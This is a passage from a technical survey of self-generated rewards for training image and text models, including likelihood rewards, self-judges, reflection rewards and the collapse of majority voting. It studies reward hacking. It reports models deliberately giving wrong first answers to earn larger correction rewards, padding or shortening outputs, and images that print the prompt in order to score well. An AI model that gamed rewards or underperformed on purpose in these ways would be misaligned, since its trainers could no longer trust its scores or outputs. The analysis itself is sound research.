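| Mao and colleagues: UniRL | Show-o | A variant of GRPO | 60 | 71 |
| Mao and colleagues: UniRL | Janus | A variant of GRPO | 60 | 65 |

The models with the lowest starting scores gained the most. UniRL's prompts follow GenEval's own templates with different objects, so its results are a weaker test of transfer. Prompt likelihood raised BAGEL's score by 5.5 points and SRUM raised it by less than 1, but the two used different prompts and training algorithms.

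### How well models read their own images

Mao and colleagues tested the premise directly by asking each model what its own images showed, using only images that matched their prompts. Show-o answered correctly 83% of the time, Janus-Pro 69%, Vila-u 68% and Janus 67%. These figures are averages, and results differ widely between skills. In the table, "draws" is the share of images that match the prompt, and "reads" is the share of those matching images that the same model describes correctly.

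| Skill | Show-o draws | Show-o reads | Janus draws | Janus reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 64 | 89 | 64 | 59 |
| Counting | 67 | 92 | 29 | 71 |
| Colours | 81 | 94 | 81 | 96 |
| Position | 25 | 10 | 49 | 20 |
| Colours of two objects | 37 | 61 | 46 | 42 |

The premise holds for colours and counting in both models but fails for position, where a model that draws badly reads even worse. Wording may explain part of this failure, since Show-o's score for reading positions rose to 81% after GRPO training with reference answers. The figures also cover only correct images, so they don't show how often a model accepts a wrong one, the error that a generator would learn to exploit in training.

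*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 646 questions that can be answered either in words or with an image. Bagel scored higher in words than in images on world knowledge (88% against 59%) and reasoning (36% against 5%). On instructions to edit an image, it scored higher when it drew the result (76%) than when it described it (59%). OmniGen2 had a far larger gap on these instructions, scoring 56% when it drew the result and 10% when it described it.

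Both understanding and generation were weak at handling numbers of objects. One task showed two kinds of object, such as three ducks and two birds, and asked for the same scene with the numbers swapped. Bagel succeeded 17% of the time in words and 8% in images, and the best model that only writes text reached 30%. The task is harder than checking a count, but the results suggest that both abilities can fail on number, and in such cases a larger external judge may not help much either.

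The gap, in which models understand images better than they generate them, is fairly recent. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes the reverse, with models that generated images well but often made errors when answering questions about generated images. However, it used separate systems for generation (Midjourney) and question answering (such as BLIP-2), so it did not compare two abilities of one model.

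Pan and colleagues tested whether a model improves more when the gap between its understanding and its generation is wider. They trained a weaker version of X-Omni that understood images about as well as the regular one (50.7 against 49.8 on MMT-Bench) but scored only 21 on GenEval, where the regular version started at 68. The weaker version then gained about 29 points (138%), and the regular version about 13 (19%). The weaker version still finished at only about 50, so good understanding did not make up for poor generation.

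### Printed prompts and plain chairs

The easiest way to make a prompt predictable from an image is to print the prompt in the image. A picture of the words "two red cups left of a blue plate" could bring every token's probability close to 1 and the mean log-likelihood close to 0, far above the −0.57 of the correct picture in the example. A reward based only on likelihood doesn't penalize this. The trained models can't have done it much, though, because their GenEval scores rose, and GenEval's detectors would find no cups in a line of text. Training can also reinforce such an image only after the model produces one by chance, which is more likely when the generator writes text well or the prompt asks for a sign or poster.

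The reward can also overlook details. If the rest of the prompt makes a word obvious, that word has a high probability whether or not the image shows the thing it names, so leaving the thing out lowers the reward only a little. Leaving out details that the prompt implies but doesn't mention may not lower it at all. Huang and colleagues give the example of hot coffee, which should probably steam even though "steam" isn't in the prompt.

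None of the training runs described here clearly shows a self-scored generator whose likelihood reward kept rising while its images got worse. Pan and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps, and the reward and the scores on three benchmarks rose together. The model's image understanding can also change during training, so the rising reward alone would not prove that the images had improved.

The effect of optimizing too narrowly is easier to show with an external reward. When Huang and colleagues trained the image generator SD3.5 on the GenEval score, its GenEval score rose from 79.8 to 92.8, but its score on TIIF's long prompts rose only from 73.2 to 75.3. Training with SpectraReward, computed by Qwen3-VL-8B, raised the GenEval score only to 85.7 but the long-prompt score to 84.6.

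None of the likelihood rewards directly measures beauty or safety, and Huang and colleagues suggest adding separate reward models for both. SRUM scores visual quality in each region, but Jin and colleagues list "Generate a particularly beautiful chair" among its failures. Reward models trained on human preferences cover appearance, but they have biases. In experiments on filling in missing parts of images, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that HPSv2, one of these models, favoured bright lighting, vivid colours and crowded detail. Averaging the preferences of several reward models made training more resistant to these biases.

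## A model's reflections and written verdicts as rewards

A vision-language model can write a reflection, in which it reviews its own answer and may revise it, or a verdict, in which it scores the answer or picks the better of two. The verdict can be used directly as a reward. Because a reflection contains no such judgment to use as a reward, training has to reward it either for its effect on an answer that a rule can check or for its form, such as its length.

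### Reflections that an answer key pays for

*SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reflection for both its effect and its form. The method first teaches Qwen2.5-VL to write reflections by imitation. Qwen2.5-VL answered 10,000 questions from existing collections, and o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, was shown the correct answers and wrote a reflection on each response. About 70% of the responses were wrong, and their reflections corrected the errors. The other reflections removed unnecessary steps. Qwen2.5-VL then trained on the full sequence of first answer, reflection and correct answer. The training loss, as printed in the paper, also covers the first answer, so the model was also trained to produce first answers, most of which were wrong.

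In the second stage, each rollout contains a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. GRPO uses the reward

$$R = 0.5\,F + 0.5\,C_1 + E + 0.25\,T + 0.1\,\exp\Big(-2\,\frac{|L - L^*|}{L_{\max} - L^*}\Big).$$

$F$ is 1 if the output has the required format, $C_1$ is 1 if the first solution is correct, and $T$ is 1 if the reflection is inside its proper tags. Each of these reward terms is otherwise 0. $L$ is the length of the rollout, and $L^*$ and $L_{\max}$ are 2 and 2.5 times the length of the original response. $E$ measures the reflection's effect on the answer.

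| First solution | Second solution | $0.5\,C_1$ | $E$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On its own, $E$ gives a higher reward for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one, which would encourage the model to produce wrong first solutions and then correct them. The separate reward for the first solution removes that incentive.

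A response can earn up to 0.85 of the 1.6 available points for its form. The format and tag rewards cancel out within a group once all the rollouts comply, but the length reward does not. If all eight rollouts are wrong both times, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so length then has as much influence as correctness has in other groups.

The table gives average accuracy over MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision, MMMU-Pro and a set of physics questions.

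| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4 |
| Imitation of reflections only | 46.6 |
| GRPO | 49.8 |
| GRPO with two rounds of thinking | 50.3 |
| SRPO without the imitation stage | 51.2 |
| SRPO without $E$ | 52.0 |
| SRPO without the length reward | 53.1 |
| SRPO | 53.5 |

SRPO beats GRPO by 3.7 points, but by only 1.4 without o4-mini's reflections, so much of the gain depends on a stronger model. A version with two rounds of thinking and a similar reward for the change between them beat GRPO by only half a point. The reflection reward also improved PPO and DAPO, so its benefit does not depend on one way of computing advantages.

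### When a second look makes answers worse

Telling a model to check its work can lower its accuracy. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (AAAI 2026). After each answer, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to evaluate the solution and give a final answer. Accuracy fell on seven of eight benchmarks, including a drop from 83.9 to 71.9 on AI2D, which tests the reading of diagrams. Some of the drop may come from the prompt's wording, which hints at a mistake.

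The table shows averages across the eight benchmarks. SCoRe is an earlier method that trains self-correction in stages, and AdaPO is the remedy Wang and colleagues propose.

| Training | First answer | After self-evaluation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.2 | −5.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 47.8 | −3.4 |
| GRPO | 57.0 | 55.8 | −1.2 |
| SCoRe | 51.8 | 54.3 | +2.5 |
| AdaPO | 57.6 | 60.2 | +2.6 |

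Reinforcement learning can teach self-evaluation, but fixed rewards tend to fail in one of two ways. When Wang and colleagues gave a larger reward for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one, the accuracy of first answers collapsed, because the model learned to answer wrongly at first to get the larger reward. When they gave a larger reward for keeping a right answer, second answers were hardly better than first ones. SRPO's total reward is also higher for keeping a right answer, so these results suggest that its model should be somewhat reluctant to change its answers.

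AdaPO lets the rewards depend on the question. Let $P$ be the share of first answers to it that are wrong, and let $\theta$ be a threshold. If the second answer is right, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{repair}} = 1 + K_1(P - \theta), \qquad R_{\text{keep}} = 1 - K_2(P - \theta),$$

and if it is wrong, they are

$$R_{\text{spoil}} = -1 + K_3 P, \qquad R_{\text{fail}} = -1 - K_4 P,$$

where "spoil" means that the first answer was right, "fail" means that both were wrong, and the factors $K$ are not negative. In the paper's example, $\theta$ is 0.6 and half of the first answers are wrong. The last column below applies the same factors to a harder question.

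| First answer, then second | $P = 0.5$ | $P = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, right | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Right, wrong | −0.75 | −0.55 |
| Wrong, wrong | −1.25 | −1.45 |

On the harder question, erring first pays again. Worse, each deliberate error raises $P$, which raises the reward for repairs further. AdaPO counters this with a separate KL penalty on the first answer, whose strength is

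$$\beta_1 = \beta_{\text{base}} + \lambda \max(R_{\text{repair}} - R_{\text{keep}},\, 0).$$

When keeping pays more, the extra penalty moves to the second answer, to discourage mere repetition.

With equal rewards for keeping and repairing, self-evaluation lowered the average from 55.1 to 53.8. Removing the adjustable KL penalty from full AdaPO lowered the averages to 56.2 for first answers and 58.6 for second answers, but first answers did not collapse. On the six benchmarks that AdaPO and SRPO share, AdaPO's final answers average 54.8 and SRPO's 55.9. AdaPO comes close without o4-mini's reflections, although the two methods used different training questions.

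Both methods check the answers against a key, so the model supplies the reflection but not the reward. Image descriptions usually have no key, so reflections on them need to be scored another way. In *Perception in Reflection*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated eight captions for each of 10,000 images and scored them with a vision-language model and a set of rules. They arranged the captions by score, from worst to best, as a dialogue with feedback between the attempts. Training taught the model to revise its captions by making high-scoring ones more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

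### A frozen judge that rescales the vote

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, use verdicts without an answer key. The policy, usually Qwen2.5-VL-7B, produces eight rollouts per question. Each rollout starts with the frequency reward $p(\hat{y}_i)$, the share of the group that gave the same answer. A frozen copy of the starting model then judges each rollout separately, given the image and the question. It gives scores from 0 to 1 for the correctness of the answer, the quality of the reasoning and the use of the image. The total score $s$ weights these at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and is 0 if the rollout has no single clear answer.

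The score does not replace the frequency reward but multiplies it by a bounded factor. With the settings used in training, this factor is

$$g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward is

$$R_i = p(\hat{y}_i)\, g(s_i) - 0.5\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is 1 for a badly formatted rollout and 0 otherwise.

The factor is 0.94 at a score of 0 and 1.03 at a score of 1, so the best possible verdict raises a reward by only about 10% over the worst. With eight rollouts, this can never reverse the order of two well-formatted answers with different vote counts, because even at four votes against three, the more common answer starts with a third more reward. The judge's verdict can only break ties and rank rollouts that share an answer.

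The earlier bar-chart example shows how little a perfect judge would change.

| Answer | Rollouts | Judge's score | Reward | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (wrong) | 4 | 0 | 0.468 | +0.67 | +0.77 |
| 30 (correct) | 3 | 1 | 0.387 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| 35 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 0.117 | −2.49 | −2.32 |

The judge nearly removes the penalty on the correct answer, but training still favours 40.

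In the experiments, however, the judge had a large effect. The ablation averages MathVision and DynaMath, a test that poses each problem in several variants. (The text says that these runs used MMR1, but the figures match those for Geometry3K.)

| Reward | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.65 | |
| Frequency alone | 22.85 | +0.2 |
| Judge alone | 24.20 | +1.6 |
| Majority vote | 24.45 | +1.8 |
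| Majority vote with judge | 25.55 | +2.9 |
| Frequency with judge | 26.90 | +4.3 |
| Full method | 27.55 | +4.9 |

Combining the frequency reward with the judge's score improves results by more than twice the sum of their separate gains, which is odd because the judge's score changes the reward so little. Part of the explanation may be groups in which every rollout gives the same answer, where the frequency reward alone gives no signal. If the judge scores four of the rollouts in such a group 1 and the others 0.5, their rewards become 1.03 and 0.98. Ordinary GRPO normalizes these to advantages of +1 and −1, so the judge's scores would determine the whole update on those questions.

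Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker result from using the judge alone as the reward partly to its scores not being comparable between questions. That explains little, since GRPO compares rollouts only within a question. They also found that responses grew noticeably longer when the judge was the only reward.

Training on Geometry3K with the full method raised the average score across five benchmarks from 34.6 to 37.9, slightly above GRPO with true labels (37.7). With training on GeoQA and MMR1, the method reached 37.0, half a point or more below training with labels. Majority voting averaged 35.4 to 36.1. Scoring the rollouts made training take 1.4 times as long.

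The method also helped on models where majority voting did harm.

| Model | MathVision: untrained | Majority vote | Full method | DynaMath: untrained | Majority vote | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 12.8 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.5 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 21.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.8 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 23.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
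| GLM-4.1V-9B | 47.8 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.6 | 40.2 | 43.4 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 38.9 |

Voting should fail on Qwen2-VL-2B, which is right so rarely that its most common answer is usually wrong. Surprisingly, the loss becomes a gain when the same model acts as its own judge. Since its verdicts cannot override the vote, the benefit may come from penalizing rollouts that are badly formatted or have no clear answer. Qwen3-VL-8B is right about half the time, so its small losses under voting need another explanation. On MathVision, its loss is about four of the 304 test problems.

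### An advantage that is never positive

The last step of the full method replaces GRPO's usual advantage with

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \log\sum_j e^{R_j} = \log\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

The paper also includes a scaling factor, set to 1. The fraction is a probability, because the fractions for the eight rollouts are positive and add up to 1. Its logarithm is therefore always negative. In the bar-chart example, the answer 40 gets −2.01, the correct answer, 30, gets −2.09, and 35 gets −2.36.

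Every update therefore lowers the probability of every rollout in the group, though it lowers the better ones slightly less. If all eight rewards are equal, ordinary GRPO doesn't change the policy, but here each rollout gets an advantage of −2.08.

Over many samples, most of this common push cancels, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. But clipping makes the cancellation inexact, and the push adds a lot of noise within any one batch. In the example, the advantages average −2.09, while the differences between them, which carry the useful information, have a standard deviation of only 0.11. Pushing down whatever the policy has just sampled may also move some probability to other outputs, which could help explain why the policy kept more variety than it did under majority voting.

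Wu and colleagues instead argue that the update makes the policy match the probabilities in the fraction, so that it keeps several good candidates rather than settling on one. Their derivation does not support this. Suppose two candidates have target probabilities $q$ of 0.7 and 0.3. A policy that maximizes $\sum_i q_i \log \pi_i$ matches them, producing the candidates 70% and 30% of the time. The method's advantages lead to maximizing $\sum_i \pi_i \log q_i$, which is highest when the policy always produces the first candidate. Apart from the KL penalty and the clipping, nothing in the objective stops the policy from settling on one answer.

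This step added only 0.8 points on MathVision, or two to three problems, and 0.5 points on DynaMath.

### Where the vote and the judge share a mistake

Wu and colleagues also compared the two signals on a batch of Geometry3K questions. Before training, the most frequent answer was right 36.3% of the time and the judge's top-ranked answer 40.2%, so the judge added a little information. After training, the figures were 48.6% and 50.3%, and the two signals gave the same answer on 73.8% of the questions. That shared answer must have been wrong on at least a quarter of all the questions.

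One such question shows a quadrilateral inside a 9-foot square, with the quadrilateral's corners dividing the square's sides in the ratio 1:2. Each side of the quadrilateral is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 6 feet, so its area is 45 square feet. The model took the side length to be 6 feet and answered 36. The frozen judge gave this answer a fairly high score, and the model still answered 36 after training.

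Training also reduced the chance that at least one of ten attempts was right, from 66% to 64% on MathVision and from 48% to 43% on DynaMath. Majority voting reduced it more, to 58% and 37%. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to agreement on wrong answers, which makes the policy try fewer alternatives.

### Should the judge stay frozen or learn?

A frozen judge keeps the target of training fixed, but it limits how far training can go. Once the judge can no longer tell the policy's answers apart, its verdicts provide no further signal. Wu and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method and suggest updating the judge during training.

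Using the current policy as the judge keeps the judge up to date, but learning to answer questions does not necessarily improve judging. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* tested the two skills separately. On two benchmarks of visual judging, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.3 before training and 57.2 after reinforcement learning on 70,000 questions. Training on 40,000 pairs of responses, with rewards for picking the one that people or GPT preferred, raised the judging score to 68.1. Further training on questions then lowered it to 62.9. Training on questions first and pairs second produced a judging score of 64.9 and better answers to questions than either kind of training alone.

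A better judge can improve results a lot. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* compared ways of choosing among 128 answers to each question, all written by the model trained on pairs.

| Choice among 128 answers | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A single answer, no choice | 54.9 |
| Majority vote | 58.3 |
| Verdicts of the untrained model | 59.4 |
| Verdicts of the trained model | 64.0 |

The untrained model's verdicts were only about a point better than a vote, much as in Wu and colleagues' comparison. This experiment used verdicts to select answers at test time, when no policy was learning to exploit them, so the gain may not carry over to training.

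*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) periodically makes the current policy the judge. The policy, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answers questions about recordings. The judge receives the same recording and compares the eight rollouts in pairs. Each rollout's verdict reward is the share of comparisons it wins, counting ties as half. If the verdicts on each pair are consistent, these shares average one half across the eight rollouts, so a lenient judge cannot inflate the reward. The method adds the verdict reward to a reward for the correct answer, with equal weight. A wrong rollout that wins every comparison therefore gets the same total reward as a correct one that loses every comparison.

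Every 200 steps, a copy of the policy replaces the judge if the policy is at least as accurate as the judge on a batch of training questions. This check also requires knowing the correct answers. Accuracy was higher than with a method that used the same base model and questions but rewarded only answers: 76.1% versus 74.6% on the audio test MMAU, 64.0% versus 60.9% on MMAR, and 62.5% versus 62.1% on MMSU.

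With a frozen external judge, accuracy on unfamiliar tests levelled off during training. Accuracy was higher with the refreshed judge at every checkpoint in the second half of training. The two judges also came from different sources, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of refreshing. Fan and colleagues also found that most of the gain disappeared when the judge was refreshed too rarely, which is better evidence that refreshing helps.

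### Judges that learn from pairs with a known order

A judge trained on its own verdicts would learn its own mistakes. The alternative is to construct pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the model produced it. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, do this with text-only models. A Challenger writes tasks on which the Solver scores badly, the Solver learns to score well on them, and the judge then trains on two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver trains to answer. In the other, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the combined result counts as better than the Solver's direct answer. For a task $x$ with better answer $y^+$ and worse answer $y^-$, the judge's loss is

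$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $J$ is the judge's score.

These assumptions about which answer is better do not always hold. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the pairs. It preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's in 87.9% of cases at first and in about 66% later, when the tasks were harder. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of cases in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. It preferred the combined answer in more than half of cases in the fourth round and in 70 to 80% later.

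The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The first score covers mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, and the second covers open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero without the combined answers | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero without the Challenger's answers | 53.68 | 19.55 |
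| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With a frozen judge, the method achieved about four fifths of the gain it made with a trained judge on checkable tasks, and three fifths on open-ended ones. The two versions performed nearly equally for the first three rounds. The frozen version then stopped improving, while the full method improved through all ten rounds. In a short run, training the judge may therefore not improve results enough to justify the extra work.

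The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on curated preferences, although Chu and colleagues describe the method as starting from "zero data". The loop therefore improves an existing standard of quality. The judge could also learn to recognize the Solver's style instead of better answers. Its score on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, improved during training, which suggests that it learned more than style.

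For images, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, use Llama-3.2-11B to create pairs of responses in which one is meant to be better. The model describes a picture and then rewrites a description with deliberate mistakes, such as a different number of storeys on a building. For questions with short answers, it samples 16 answers. If at least five samples agree on the most frequent answer, it pairs that answer with a different one chosen at random. The model then judges each pair in both orders. Lin and colleagues keep its reasoning only if it picks the intended answer both times, fine-tune the model on that reasoning, and repeat the cycle. The share of examples kept grew from 19% to 43% over four rounds.

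The judge's score on VL-RewardBench rose from 0.383 to 0.538 (the abstract gives 0.51). The task is to pick the better of two responses, so random guessing would score about 0.50, and much of the improvement only brought the judge up to chance. The test is hard, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.536, but a judge this close to chance would provide a very noisy reward. On a second benchmark, the judge's score on safety questions rose only from 0.317 to 0.329. The training pairs contained no deliberately harmful responses, so the judge had little opportunity to learn about them.

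A judge trained on majority-vote pairs outperformed one trained on pairs built from the true answers. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the amount of data, because more of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter. With equal amounts of data, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, and then learn from those reasons. They evaluated the judge on benchmarks but did not train a policy with it, so its value as a source of reward is still unknown.

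*PhyCritic* (2026) trains a judge for questions about the physical world, such as those a robot faces. The judge answers the question itself before comparing two responses, and training rewards both its answer and its choice between the responses.

### Verdicts split into criteria

A judge can also score an output against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. The three scores in Wu and colleagues' method form a small rubric that stays the same for every question. Other methods adapt the criteria. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EvoRubrics, which trains the rubric writer together with the policy, and two methods that alternate between training the rubric writer and training the judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists several recent systems that use explicit criteria to build reward models or preferences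 for multimodal training.

Rubric scores in multimodal training can also come from a model other than the policy. *Genesis* (2026) trains models to reason about images and uses Qwen3-32B to score each output on three criteria. Qwen3-32B reads only text, so it can compare the reasoning with the question and the reference answer but cannot see the image. The judge in AudioRSI is a copy of a model smaller than Qwen3-32B, but it can check a claim against the recording.

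Scores can be unreliable even when a verdict is split into criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges often give a high score on a criterion even when the response lacks the required information or action, a weakness that a policy can learn to exploit.

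## Why training on a model's own agreement first helps and then fails

Most of the results so far compare a model before and after training, which shows whether a self-generated reward helped over one run but not what a longer run would have done. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models on such rewards for longer. Accuracy nearly always rose at first, about as fast as with true labels, and later collapsed while the reward kept rising. They attribute both the rise and the collapse to sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on the outputs the model already favoured.

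### How a majority vote sharpens a policy

Take a single question and let $p$ be the total probability that the policy gives to its most frequent answer. Now imagine that an update goes all the way to the best policy for the majority-vote reward (1 for that answer, 0 otherwise), with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy before the update. The quantity to maximize is

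$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}[r(o)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Define a second policy $\pi^*(o) = \pi_{\text{old}}(o)\, e^{r(o)/\beta} / Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. It multiplies the weight of every majority rollout by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the other weights alone. The majority's new probability is therefore

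$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each update multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, one answer starting at $p = 0.40$ and a second at 0.35, three updates give the following probabilities.

| Updates | Majority answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

This calculation doesn't use the true answer, so the reward is the same whichever answer is right. Accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 93% if the majority is right, but falls from 35% to 4% if the second answer is right.

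The value $\beta = 1$ is only for illustration. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, which makes $e^{1/\beta}$ about 70 billion, so a single complete update would take $p$ from 0.40 to practically 1. Real training is slower because each gradient step covers only a small part of that distance.

The formula also measures the penalty from the policy just before each update, while GRPO normally measures it from a frozen reference copy. The difference matters when the penalty is strong. With a frozen copy and $\beta = 1$, repeated updates would stop at 0.64, because the best policy would stay the same. With $\beta = 0.04$, they would stop within a ten-billionth of 1, so the penalty would offer practically no protection. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that adding a penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps and made training noisier.

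### What the convergence theorem assumes

He et al. use the one-step formula to prove a convergence theorem. If the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update raises its probability $p$, then $p$ converges to 1, and the gap $1-p$ shrinks geometrically at the rate $e^{-1/\beta}$. The final policy produces only rollouts that end in the original majority answer, and the relative probabilities of those rollouts are the same as before training.

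The stated rate is too fast for real training. Even with complete updates it holds only in the limit. In the example above, the gap goes from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07, so successive updates leave 59%, 47% and 41% of it, and only later does the figure approach $e^{-1}$, or 37%. If each update covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance, the gap near the end shrinks by the factor

$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}),$$

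which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when $\eta = 1$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$ the factor is 0.994, so halving the gap takes about 110 updates instead of one. The paper's appendix contains this factor and reserves the faster rate for complete updates, although the theorem in the main text does not.

The main text's assumption of progress is also too weak, because a probability that rises at every step could still level off at 0.7. The appendix fixes this by requiring that $\eta$ never fall below some fixed positive minimum. The conclusion then holds, and only the speed changes.

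The assumption of a stable majority is more doubtful in practice. To test it, He and colleagues trained on four single problems with 1,024 rollouts per step. For each problem, the most common answer never changed, and its share of the rollouts rose from between 7 and 15% to between 98.5 and 99.8% after 50 steps. Ordinary training uses about eight rollouts, which makes the vote much less stable. In a group of eight, an answer with probability 0.35 gets more votes than one with probability 0.40 about 36% of the time. Sharpening will still converge on one of the leading answers, but which one depends partly on chance.

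The theorem covers only majority voting. The paper sketches a similar argument for rewards based on confidence, but that argument does not cover self-certainty (the distance of the policy's predictions from the uniform distribution), because an output with high self-certainty is not necessarily a probable one.

### Early parity and late collapse

The main experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and tested it on three sets of problems from American competitions. Early in training, majority voting matched or beat training with true labels on all three. The two runs then diverged. The majority-vote reward kept rising, while accuracy and the share of rollouts whose reward agreed with the true one both fell.

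He and colleagues then varied the settings to see whether better engineering would prevent this.

| Setting for majority voting | Result |
|---|---|
| Updates on one rollout group at a time | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 rollouts per question | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 rollouts per question | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 4 or 8 rollouts per question | No collapse in one pass through the data |
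| The most stable settings combined | Collapse at about 1,000 steps, or four passes |

In the first row, many small updates on one batch mean that the later updates use rewards from an earlier version of the policy. More rollouts make it easier to identify the policy's most likely answer, but this helps only if that answer is correct.

The five rewards in the comparison failed in three ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the raw probability of an output led to very short answers, because each additional token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token output has a probability of 0.35 and a five-token output has 0.59. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favors predictable text, so the model padded its outputs with repetition when the reward was based on average log-probability or average token entropy.

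He and colleagues conclude from these runs that collapse is inevitable and only its timing varies, but two of their results don't quite support calling it inevitable. Self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much at any number of rollouts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on another model's written reasoning, more than 80% of majority-vote rewards stayed correct throughout the run. Longer training might have changed both results, but that is an extrapolation.

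I would not read the first of these exceptions as a recommendation of self-certainty, however.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same reward collapsed in every combination of model and subject, in one case after about 200 steps.

### One problem at a time

To see how training affects individual answers, He and colleagues trained 25 copies of the model, each for 100 passes on a different problem from MATH-500, a standard test set. They used the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

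Training on wrong answers can still help the model with other problems. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of six problems where the most rewarded rollout was mostly wrong. This led the model to correctly answer two other problems it had been getting wrong, the same two that had improved when it trained on them directly. On such problems the model is already close to choosing the right answer, and a general increase in confidence is enough to make it do so.

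Results from TTRL, a text-only method with the same reward as MM-UPT, also exceed the limit implied by the theorem. If training only moved each question to its original majority answer, a single answer from the trained model could at best be as accurate as a large vote by the untrained one. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After 100 training passes over the same problems without labels, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5B model, the vote was right 37.3% of the time and single answers after training 48.9%. The test is small, but gaps of 17 and 12 points are hard to attribute to noise. Learning on some questions must have changed the answers to others, an effect the theorem omits because it treats each question separately.

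### Few problems are safer than many

The number of training problems strongly affects whether training collapses. He et al. drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 steps with a batch size of 32. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repetitions.

With 32 problems, the majority-vote reward quickly approached 1, as it does in a collapse, but true accuracy on those problems stayed high. The researchers also tried a very unfavourable set of 32 problems, on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 steps, none of the majority labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

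Their explanation is that a model can memorize 32 answers through small, local changes to its weights, whereas a large set forces changes that affect everything. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point partly supports this. It reached only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512.

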